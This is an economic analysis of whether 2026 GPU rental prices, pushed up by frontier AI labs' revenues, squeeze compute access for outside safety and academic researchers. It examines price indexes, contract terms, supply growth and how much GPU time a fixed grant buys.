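# Whether compute prices driven by AI lab revenues squeeze out safety and academic research

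## What is being claimed, and how would one test it?

Researchers who study artificial intelligence need the same chips as the companies that sell it, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Data-center owners rent out a large part of the supply. During 2026 rents rose, while a few frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the most capable AI models) earned more from each chip and bid for more chips. Some funders of independent research now worry about access to compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a 2026 call for grant proposals, says that most projects rent their compute, that prices are increasing and that access may not be reliable in future. It gives no figures for research already lost. It is harder than it looks to determine whether "outside researchers", meaning safety and academic researchers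 who do not work for a frontier lab, have lost compute because of this price rise.

### What researchers do with chips

Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplications, and a GPU does many of them at once. The chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, and its speed determines how long an experiment takes. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) listed an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop card with 24 gigabytes of memory, at $1,300, and an A100, a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes and over four times the speed, at $19,000.

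Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B, a small language model, would take 18 days on four A100s, or about 1,730 GPU-hours. On four H100s, the A100's successor, it would take 8 days, or about 770 GPU-hours. Because some chips do more computation per hour than others, analysts often convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

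Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Pre-training does this from scratch on a huge body of data, and fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model with much less. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves. It consists largely of inference, often with many repeated runs on long tasks.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an output, so they have to read and alter the model's internal numbers as it runs. A lab's paid online service does not normally allow that, so an outside researcher needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and chips with enough memory to hold it. Evaluators, however, can often test a closed model through the lab's online service, in which case chip prices affect them only indirectly, through what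 the lab charges per request.

Most academics are not trying to build rivals to commercial models. In an April 2024 survey of 50 academics by Khandelwal and colleagues, between 70 and 80% used GPUs for fine-tuning, inference or training small models, and 57% for analyzing models. Only 17% pre-trained models, and those had under a billion parameters.

### How researchers get chips

A university or nonprofit can buy its own machines instead of renting. Owning costs less than renting if the machine stays busy. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that an eight-A100 machine costs under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Higher rents don't affect an owner who bought before they rose until the machine needs replacing.

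AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes several ways to rent compute in *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*. With on-demand rental, customers pay for the time they use and make no commitment. Spot rental uses capacity that would otherwise stand idle. According to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*, it costs up to 90% less than on-demand, but Amazon can take the machine back with two minutes' notice. With contract rental, customers commit for longer, typically months or years, and large customers negotiate the price. Unlike general cloud companies such as Amazon, "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius mainly rent out AI chips.

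An allocation is a grant of time on a shared computer, usually after an application. ACCESS, a program that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, awards time in its own currency, also called credits. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* explains that researchers trade these credits for GPU-hours on a particular machine at a fixed rate. Market rents do not affect this rate. But a machine's operator can decline a request because the machine is too busy, so scarcity on a public computer shows up as refusals and queues.

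Compute credits from a company or a charity are vouchers for cloud or model use, and most are denominated in money. A reader who replied to *Just Compute*, a forum proposal for a charity that would buy chips and share them among researchers, pointed out that such credits don't gain value when GPU-hours do. If the price of a GPU-hour rises, a $10,000 voucher buys fewer hours.

The remaining way is to take a job at a frontier lab, where managers decide which teams get the chips.

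A rise in rents affects some researchers much more than others. In the April 2024 survey, 85% of the academics had no cloud budget and relied mostly on machines at their own institutions. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, but if the figure is roughly right, most academics do not pay the market rent. Most of the safety projects that Foresight Institute describes do pay it.

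### The claim

The claim is that frontier labs earn more from each chip than they used to, so they can and do pay more for additional chips. Chip owners would then raise their rental prices to match, and researchers whose budgets have not grown would get less compute.

*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) is podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel puts the base cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt of data-center power and says that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A buyer in that position can outbid nearly anyone and still make money.

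Higher lab revenues can raise compute prices and squeeze out researchers even if no contract mentions those revenues, just as rents in a town go up when a well-paying employer arrives, though no lease refers to anyone's salary. The link can be loose because new supply may hold compute prices down, labs may keep the extra income as profit, and researchers' budgets may grow too.

### Four routes to a loss

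The chain could leave less compute for research in four ways. They need separate names because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

In the *budget route*, higher prices reduce the hours a fixed budget can buy. A budget *B* buys *B/p* hours at price *p*, so if the price rises from *p₀* to *p₁*, the share of hours lost is 1 − *p₀/p₁*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. $10,000 buys about 5,900 hours at the first price and about 4,300 at the second, a loss of 28%. The loss is smaller if the researcher can move money from elsewhere. Foresight's grants typically run from $30,000 to $100,000, and a project that spends most of such a grant on salaries might cover the higher compute price by trimming something else.

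In the *refusal route*, a seller with more customers than chips can turn away anyone who wants eight GPUs for two weeks, whatever their budget, and keep the capacity for a customer who will take a thousand for three years. The posted price may hardly change. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had it were keeping it.

Under the *donor route*, companies and charities that give compute away become less generous because the opportunity cost rises, meaning what the chips would have earned in their best alternative use. A cloud company gives up almost no revenue when it lends idle chips to a university, but it gives up the full rent once paying customers are waiting for the same chips.

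In the *internal route*, a frontier lab that can earn more by serving customers has a reason to take chips away from its own safety teams. Labs do move chips between uses. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that OpenAI was closing Sora, its video-generation app, to free compute for coding and business products. But Sora was a consumer product, so its closure is not evidence about safety research.

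### What would count as squeeze-out

Squeeze-out means a loss of research compute, or of research, that would not have happened if prices had stayed lower. A test has to compare what researchers got in 2026 with what they would have got that year if rents had been lower, which can only be estimated.

Universities have far fewer chips than industry, but that gap predates the price rise, so it can't show whether higher prices squeeze out research. Khandelwal and colleagues ran their survey a year and a half before H100 contract prices reached their October 2025 low. Even then, the typical academic could use only about four GPUs for days at a time. Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's compute at three out of five or lower, and one reported waits of up to two or three days. If the same survey found the same complaints today, we could not infer anything from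 them about the effect of prices.

A measured fall in researchers' compute could have a cause other than price, such as lost grants. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the share of proposals funded fell from 26% to 19%. A research group that lost its grant that year would have lost compute even if prices had not risen.

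A better test compares people or chips that the price rise hit hard with others that it hit less. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) does this for a different source of GPU demand, the cryptocurrency Pearl, whose miners earn coins by running GPUs. After mining software came out in May 2026, prices for budget GPUs on the rental marketplace vast.ai rose by about 38%. Some of that rise might have come from general demand for AI, so Basu also looked at data-center GPUs, which miners used less, and found a rise of about 15% over the same period. The difference of 23 percentage points is the estimated effect of Pearl. This method, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if both prices would have risen by the same percentage without the miners. For a researcher who rents 100 GPU-hours a month, the bill went from $15 to $21, and by this estimate mining accounts for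 about $3.50 of the increase.

Basu also writes that the miners displaced research workloads, but the data do not support this. The share of budget machines in use rose from 57% to 94%, and Basu attributes the whole increase, about 740 of 2,000 machines, to mining. If so, everyone else was still renting 57% of the machines, but at a higher price. Some researchers may have left and other customers taken their place, but the data do not show this, and even a well-estimated price effect is not enough to establish that researchers lost compute.

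The same design would be harder to apply to the frontier labs. The labs compete for data-center chips, which are Basu's comparison group, so those chips could not serve as the unaffected group. Older consumer cards come closest to being unaffected, but renters who can no longer afford an H100 may switch to those cards and raise their price too. That would make the labs' effect look smaller than it is.

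The table sets out what to look for on each route.

| Route | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Researchers with unchanged budgets use fewer GPU-hours or cancel planned experiments over cost; those who rent lose more than those who own | Budgets keep pace with rents; renters and owners fare alike |
| Refusal | Sellers reject small orders at the posted price, lengthen minimum terms or leave buyers waiting | A few chips for a few days stay available at the posted price |
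| Donor | Donors give fewer GPU-hours as rents rise, and name paying customers as the reason | The hours given, and not just their dollar value, hold steady or grow |
| Internal | Safety teams lose chips when customer demand jumps; staff or documents connect the two | Safety teams keep their chips through such jumps, or get more |

Inside a lab, revenue raises the value of the lab's chips to customers, but it also pays for more chips. If a lab triples its compute while the safety teams' share halves, those teams have one and a half times as much compute as before. A falling share is therefore weak evidence of a loss. A rising total doesn't rule out a loss either, since the teams might have had still more if customers had wanted less.

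ACCESS (2024) provides a baseline. It announced that in its September 2024 round for large projects, the average applicant received 90% of the time requested, and the machines had room for more. If that figure has since fallen sharply, one explanation would be that researchers who can no longer afford to rent compute are applying for public machines instead. A surge of applicants for any other reason would look the same, so it would matter why applicants say they applied. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (The Information, December 2026) cites brokers who said that some AI startups had spare servers to rent out. That counts against the refusal route if the servers reach people who want a handful of chips for a month, but hardly at all if they go in bulk to another AI company.

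Published papers are a poor place to look for the damage because they often leave out or understate the compute used. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that only about 17% of papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 gave the number of GPUs. For 140 papers, they compared the published figure with what the first author told them. In 46% of cases, the author had used more than the paper reported, partly on unpublished experiments.

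Losing compute also doesn't necessarily mean losing research. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and ranked those with usable figures by the hardware they reported. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth had 84 to 90% of the GPU capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. On that estimate, papers by a researcher who loses a quarter of their GPU-hours should on average be cited about as often as before.

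That result should lower estimates of the harm, but by less than it first appears. Chen and colleagues measured the size of the machine, not the hours spent on it, and they could only count papers that exist. Their data therefore omit experiments that nobody ran for lack of chips. They also don't capture the harm when a safety evaluation finishes a month after a model's release, if the delay only removed the chance to change the release decision.

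## Why would the price of compute follow what AI labs earn?

Demand for AI chips is what economists call derived demand. Customers want software written or questions answered, and companies rent chips to provide that. A company will therefore pay no more for an hour of chip time than it can earn from that hour. The actual price may be far lower, because it also depends on how many chips there are and who else wants them.

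Suppose there are 100 chips. AI labs earn $10 an hour from each chip and want 40. Startups that host open-weight models earn $4 and want 50. Researchers can pay $2 from their grants and want 20. Together they want 110 chips, so researchers get only 10 and the price settles at $2. The labs also pay $2 and keep the other $8. Now the labs find more customers and want 60 chips. Labs and startups together want 110, so owners can charge $4 and researchers get nothing. The price has doubled, although each chip still earns the labs $10. It would reach $10 only if the labs wanted more than 100 chips and had to bid against each other. If owners could quickly install 20 more chips, the price would fall back to $2 and researchers would again get 10.

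Whether real compute prices follow lab revenues depends on how fast the labs' demand grows compared with supply, and on how close the labs are to wanting all the available compute.

### The argument from revenue growth

In a mid-2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that compute may become much more expensive. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in a year, while a lab's compute grows about threefold a year. He expected Anthropic to end 2026 with $100–150 billion of revenue. That must be an annual rate, since *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Another tenfold rise would bring the rate to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Patel asks what would have to be true for that to happen, but doesn't predict that it will.

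He gives three ways to close the gap between tenfold and threefold. Labs' profit margins can rise, compute can get more expensive, or labs can use more of their compute for inference, which is the part that brings in money. In symbols,

*R* = *C* × *s* × *p* / (1 − *m*)

where *R* is revenue, *C* is the lab's compute, *s* is the share used for inference, *p* is the price of compute and *m* is the profit margin on inference. If *R* grows tenfold and *C* threefold, the rest of the right-hand side has to grow 3.3-fold.

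Dwarkesh Patel puts Anthropic's margin at 40% in 2025 and probably over 80% in 2026 for inference on Fable, its leading model. A rise in the margin *m* from 40% to 80% triples 1/(1 − *m*), which closes nearly the whole gap, so the past year's revenue growth needed hardly any increase in the price of compute. Higher margins would not as easily explain the next year's growth, because the margin would have to rise from 80% to 94% to supply another factor of 3.3 on its own, which Patel finds "quite crazy". Labs would also rather not take more chips away from training, so the remaining explanation would be a higher price of compute.

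This reasoning has a gap. The term *p*/(1 − *m*) is what customers pay for each unit of inference compute, so the formula implies that they must pay more but doesn't determine how the lab and the chip owner divide the money. If customers won't pay more, a higher price of compute only cuts the lab's margin. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's essay made a similar objection, that the essay confuses a chip's value with its price.

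The objection applies most clearly to his example of an AI engineer. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, he writes, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current wages, or 15 times the spot price. That is about $28.50 an hour. His multiple implies a spot price of about $1.90, but SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* listed the H100 at $2.82, which would make the multiple ten. Like the labs' $10 in the example above, though, $28.50 is the most a buyer would pay. The chip would rent for that much only if buyers with such models wanted more chips than existed.

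Anthropic's revenue per megawatt has been as much as three to five times the base cost of compute, according to Dylan Patel's figures. The ratio is lower for the company as a whole because it also pays for training. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At twice the price, that compute would have cost $11.2 billion, nearly all of the revenue. Anthropic can therefore pay a very high price for extra chips to serve customers, but it could not yet pay that price for every chip it uses.

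### How fast can supply grow?

A price rise caused by growing demand lasts only as long as supply lags. Dwarkesh Patel breaks the yearly growth of compute, a factor of 3.0, into three factors that multiply together. Better chips contribute 1.4 and new factories 1.2. A shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, limits the factories until at least 2030. The largest factor, 1.8, comes from shifting advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, from other devices to AI chips.

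The last factor can't continue for long. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's share of wafers on N3, a leading manufacturing process, to go from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Taking the remaining 14 points could raise output by at most another 16%. Without this source of growth, the other factors multiply to 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7-fold growth a year.

These factors describe how many chips the industry makes each year, which grows at a different rate from the installed stock. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and that the total stock tripled. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that chip sales were growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dwarkesh Patel's threefold figure is therefore somewhat high for yearly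 output, though it matches the growth of the stock in 2025.

The total stock of compute can keep growing quickly even when sales growth slows. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total had tripled during the year, about 13 million were sold in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, chipmakers would sell about 33 million that year, bringing the total to 53 million. If sales then grew only 1.7-fold in 2027, the total would still roughly double, to about 110 million. So even if chipmakers had no more wafers to divert from other devices to AI, the world would keep adding a great deal of compute, though at a slower rate than the labs have been growing.

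High prices should encourage manufacturers to expand faster. In an interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that about $6 billion of factory investment yields enough chips each year for another gigawatt of data centers, which then earns about $100 billion a year. He asked why someone wouldn't pay whatever it takes to make more EUV machines. Dylan Patel answered that they will, but that the signal takes years to travel down the supply chain. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for those machines, has only recently accepted that it needs to supply enough for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Epoch AI gave another reason for slow expansion in 2025, which is that the returns on a huge expansion are uncertain and a company that overestimates them loses enormous sums.

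### How much of the world's compute do the labs use?

A few labs' willingness to pay would set the price of compute if they used nearly all the chips, but the five best-supplied developers probably had less than half. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates start from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Because new chips take time to install, Epoch AI assumes that about 16 million were operating, or 12 million if installation takes two quarters instead of one. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) 600,000 to 700,000, which together is 20 to 30% of operating compute. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's total, but much of it goes to recommending posts and advertisements or, in Google's case, to customers who rent it. Epoch AI's first guess is that the two companies' frontier labs together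 use about 15% of the world total.

Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual work. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers.

In the earlier example's terms, the last renter is probably still somebody other than a frontier lab, and the price is near what that renter can pay. The renter might be one of the sellers Dylan Patel describes. At $10–15 million per megawatt, anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, download the open-weight model Kimi and sell access to it for more than the compute costs. Such sellers are now pushing that price up. He thinks the two leading labs would have to outbid them at $25–50 million per megawatt to take 70 to 80% of the compute added in 2028.

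The labs' demand for chips can still push prices up well before then. Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the "most likely culprits" behind a rise of about 30% in GPU-hour prices during early 2026, based on their size and how fast they are growing. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's total grew threefold. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times its 2025 spending, and both companies were signing new contracts with Amazon and others. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies have 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, their share will double in about two and a half years.

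This evidence is circumstantial, because Epoch AI did not compare chips the labs wanted with chips they didn't, and it says demand for open-weight models may also be surging. Dylan Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of the compute coming online in 2026, so other customers are taking about two thirds.

SemiAnalysis, which arranges rentals, has more direct evidence. Labs usually rent tens of thousands of chips for four or five years, terms no academic would seek. But in early 2026 they were also taking shorter contracts to fill gaps, and renewing contracts on their old H100 and H200 clusters instead of letting them expire. Those older chips would otherwise have returned to the market for shorter rentals, which smaller customers use.

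### What SpaceX charges

Some recent rental prices came much closer to what a lab can earn. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent roughly 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and weeks later agreed to rent about 110,000 to Google for $920 million a month. At about 730 hours a month, Anthropic pays about $5.30 per GPU-hour and Google about $11.50. The chips differ, and Google's fee also covers other processors and memory. Google gets GB200s and GB300s, according to Dwarkesh Patel, who puts Google's price at about twice the spot price for those chips.

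SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s. At that ratio, Anthropic's peak revenue of $50 million per megawatt is about $11.90 per GPU-hour.

| | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| H100, SemiAnalysis listing | 2.82 |
| B200, SemiAnalysis listing, April 2026 | 3.68 |
| Anthropic's rental from SpaceX | about 5.30 |
| Google's rental from SpaceX | about 11.50 |
| Anthropic's peak revenue, converted | about 11.90 |
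| H100 doing an engineer's work (hypothetical) | about 28.50 |

If Google earned as much from the chips it rents from SpaceX as Anthropic earned from its chips at its peak, almost all of that income would go to SpaceX. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a chip's owner can sometimes capture most of the income from it.

SpaceX could charge so much because it had already built the machines for its own models and then sold to buyers who were in a hurry. Google described its rental as bridge capacity for a surge in demand, according to The Next Web. Dylan Patel explained that most cloud companies need a customer's signature before a bank will lend them the money to build, so the customer negotiates before the chips exist and gets a better price. Patel expects most compute to sell for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

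The rentals have grown since. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are now worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, Zinner reports, and payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so neither is as firmly committed to these prices as the $120.5 billion total suggests.

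The deals may not have made compute scarcer for researchers, because the chips that SpaceX rented out in May came from xAI's own data centers, not from the rental market. If SpaceX had kept them, Anthropic might have looked elsewhere for another 325,000 GPUs. The deals may do more harm by showing other owners of chips what a lab will pay.

### Do any contracts tie the price of compute to revenue?

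Compute prices would follow lab revenue automatically if a lab agreed to give the chip owner a percentage of its sales. Anthropic's disclosed cloud contracts set fixed minimums instead. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. The original SpaceX agreement set a flat monthly fee. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic blacked out some chip prices in the contracts it published. Those prices could follow a more complicated formula.

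Indexing, where the rent moves with a published market price, also seems rare. BCG, a consulting firm, writes that most long-term commitments have fixed rates and that indexed contracts are something the market could develop. Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026) reports that two large exchange operators, CME and the Intercontinental Exchange, were planning futures contracts based on GPU price indices. Those plans still needed regulators' approval in July 2026.

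Some related agreements do depend on revenue. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing, and access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. This gives a growing lab more money to bid for chips but doesn't change the price of each chip. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, the cloud company keeps part of the payment (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). A cloud company that runs those models on its own chips therefore earns more from the chips when Anthropic's sales through it rise, without any change in rent.

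Nvidia has gone further with smaller companies, announcing in July 2026 that some AI clouds would pay it a share of their revenue on top of the price of the chips. In a related arrangement described by SemiAnalysis, Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum income and takes part of anything above it. One neocloud, Sharon AI, has signed a six-year agreement covering up to 40,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. In these deals Nvidia gets a share of what the cloud company earns, whoever its customers are. Tom's Hardware also cites a Bloomberg report that AI developers can receive credits for model use in return for a share of their future sales. That comes closest to a revenue-sharing contract for compute, but Nvidia designed the scheme for young companies that struggle to get financing, not for frontier labs.

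So the link between revenue and price works mainly through bidding. A renter with a fixed contract doesn't feel it until the contract ends.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

Cheap rivals could hold down the labs' revenues. If an open-weight model does nearly the same work for a fraction of the price, a lab can't charge enough to outbid everyone for chips. Dwarkesh Patel replies with the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to a good and a bad version of a product makes the good one relatively cheaper. If an H100 cost $20 an hour, he argues, it would be foolish to spend that on a weak model that needs more computation to finish the same task. This argument holds only if the better model needs less compute per finished task, which some of his readers doubt because open-weight models are often smaller.

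Open-weight rivals offer researchers only limited relief from compute prices, because the companies that host those models need chips too. If customers leave Anthropic for Kimi, Anthropic bids less for chips and Kimi's hosts bid more. Prices fall only if the new model needs less compute for the same work and customers don't respond by asking for more work. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, and argued that this would probably increase total spending on compute.

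Another objection to the $250,000 figure is that ten million extra software engineers would presumably not all be worth as much as the first. Dwarkesh Patel answers that economists reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to go round, which they call the lump-of-labor fallacy. Skilled immigrants, for instance, generally don't lower wages in the long run. But immigrants also spend their wages, and they arrive over years, as his readers pointed out, whereas a company can copy an AI worker onto every available chip at once. If all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 rented for $250,000 a year, the total would be $5 trillion, or about 15% of US economic output. The figure is therefore more plausible as the rent for the first few chips than as the market price for all of them.

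Predictions of lasting scarcity also have a poor record. Dwarkesh Patel cites the Simon–Ehrlich wager. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990, and lost because people found more metal and better substitutes. Patel thinks compute supply responds more slowly than mining does, but he still expects compute to become cheap again eventually. The wager ran for ten years, though, and a shortage of only two or three years would be enough to ruin a research project on a one-year grant.

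Prices may also have risen for reasons other than lab revenues. SemiAnalysis reports that when memory chips became much more expensive in January 2026, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. It also attributes much of the new demand to video and image generation. By the middle of the year, it saw financing as one of the main obstacles to adding compute. These causes are partly connected to the labs, since AI demand helped make memory scarce.

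H100s installed in 2023 offer a partial check on whether higher costs explain compute prices. Their owners don't pay 2026 prices for memory or 2026 interest rates on new loans, yet SemiAnalysis found these chips renting again at the rates customers had agreed to two or three years earlier. Higher costs can explain that only indirectly, by keeping newer chips off the market, and the stock of chips was still growing fast. Demand must therefore have grown even faster. Nobody has yet measured how much of that demand came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

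## How far have prices risen, and can small buyers still rent?

H100 rents fell for more than two years before they rose. SemiAnalysis, which surveys over 100 buyers and sellers of GPU time every month, lists the price of a one-year contract as about $3.05 per GPU-hour in the first half of 2023, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.40 in April 2026. By April 2026, the rise had undone about half of the earlier fall, and prices were roughly the same as two years before.

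By 2025, SemiAnalysis called GPU rental a buyers' market, with many cloud providers competing for mostly the same customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the new Blackwell generation shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". The Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell includes the B200 and B300. Hopper rents firmed in late 2025, although most of the industry had expected them to keep dropping as Blackwell chips arrived. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time.

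The table gives SemiAnalysis' H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour. Where it publishes a range, the figure is the midpoint.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.75 | 1.95 |
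| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.60 | 1.78 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.40 |

Between October and March, the contract price of an H100 rose 38% while the composite index for the same chip fell by four cents. Both figures come from the same firm, so "the price of an H100" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one they mean.

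### What the indexes measure

The one-year series comes from a survey of negotiated contracts, which SemiAnalysis checks against deals it helped to arrange. The composite combines that survey with prices collected every hour from clouds and marketplaces, and gives the largest clouds the most weight. Posted prices lag behind demand because, SemiAnalysis explains, cloud companies usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so when demand rises, the machines fill up before the price goes up.

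Other firms build their price indexes from different data. Ornn, a trading platform for compute, uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. Silicon Data (2025) announced an H100 index that draws on 3.5 million prices from many rental platforms and adjusts for differences between machines. Platts, an agency best known for oil prices, began publishing daily prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 on December 1, 2026, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible rental, according to 吳 (2026) in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*.

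These methods can produce very different results for the same month. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to Silicon Data's figures, shows the B200's price rising 24% in March 2026 while the H100's barely changed. In SemiAnalysis' survey, the one-year H100 price rose 13% that month. According to Tunguz, the B200's price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in the six weeks from early March. Ornn tracks spot prices, which vary more than contract prices because they cover whatever capacity is free.

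In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate across 36 listings was $3.53. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, which suits an investor, but someone who wants four GPUs for a week is more likely to pay something near the advertised rate.

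Advertised rates vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s in July for between $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces and $12.29 on the largest clouds, with Google at about $11.06. CoreWeave listed the H100 at $6.16 in August, according to Spheron's *CoreWeave GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Spheron competes with CoreWeave, though it notes that most CoreWeave customers have long contracts and don't pay the list price. A researcher can save far more by shopping around than the whole 2026 price rise added, unless their university has approved only one large cloud.

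### Newer chips rose more than the H100

| Source and date (2026) | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, early March | – | about 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Ornn, about six weeks later | – | about 3.15 | 4.95 |
| Ornn, September 7 | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 |
| CoreWeave list prices, August | 6.16 | 6.31 | 8.60 |
| "Implied" prices, November 28 | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 |

The first two H200 figures are calculated from Tunguz's statement that the B200 cost $0.28 more than the H200 in March and $1.80 more in April. The September figures come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index it uses. Only the Ornn rows can safely be compared with each other.

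According to Ornn, B200 prices nearly tripled between March and September, and H200 prices more than doubled. The exact multiples are uncertain, because early March may have been an unusually low starting point and Silicon Data reported a much smaller B200 rise for that month. But all the figures show prices rising. The H100 contract price, which most accounts of the shortage quote, therefore understates the increase for anyone who needs the newer chips, for instance because the model they study won't fit in an H100's memory.

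H100 prices also swung considerably within the year. A financial product that Ornn bases on H100 rents peaked at $2.94 on May 25, then fell 3 to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. The underlying index was $2.69 in early August and $3.28 a month later. At the end of November, Phillips (2026) used Silicon Data's figures in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* to show that GPU rents had risen over the year while the price of using AI models had fallen.

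### What a $100,000 grant buys

The table shows how much research time a grant of fixed size buys at these prices. Each block uses a single index, so the hours are comparable within a block but not between blocks.

| Index | Date | $ per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | 1.70 | 58,800 |
| | March 2026 | 2.35 | 42,600 |
| | April 2026 | 2.40 | 41,700 |
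| Ornn, H100 | early August 2026 | 2.69 | 37,200 |
| | September 7, 2026 | 3.28 | 30,500 |
| Ornn, B200 | early March 2026 | 2.31 | 43,300 |
| | September 7, 2026 | 6.75 | 14,800 |

At one-year contract prices, the grant would buy 29% fewer H100-hours in April, the latest month in that series, than six months earlier. At the October transaction price of $2.74 per hour, it would buy 36,500 hours. This suggests that the loss had not reversed by autumn, but the October price comes from a different index.

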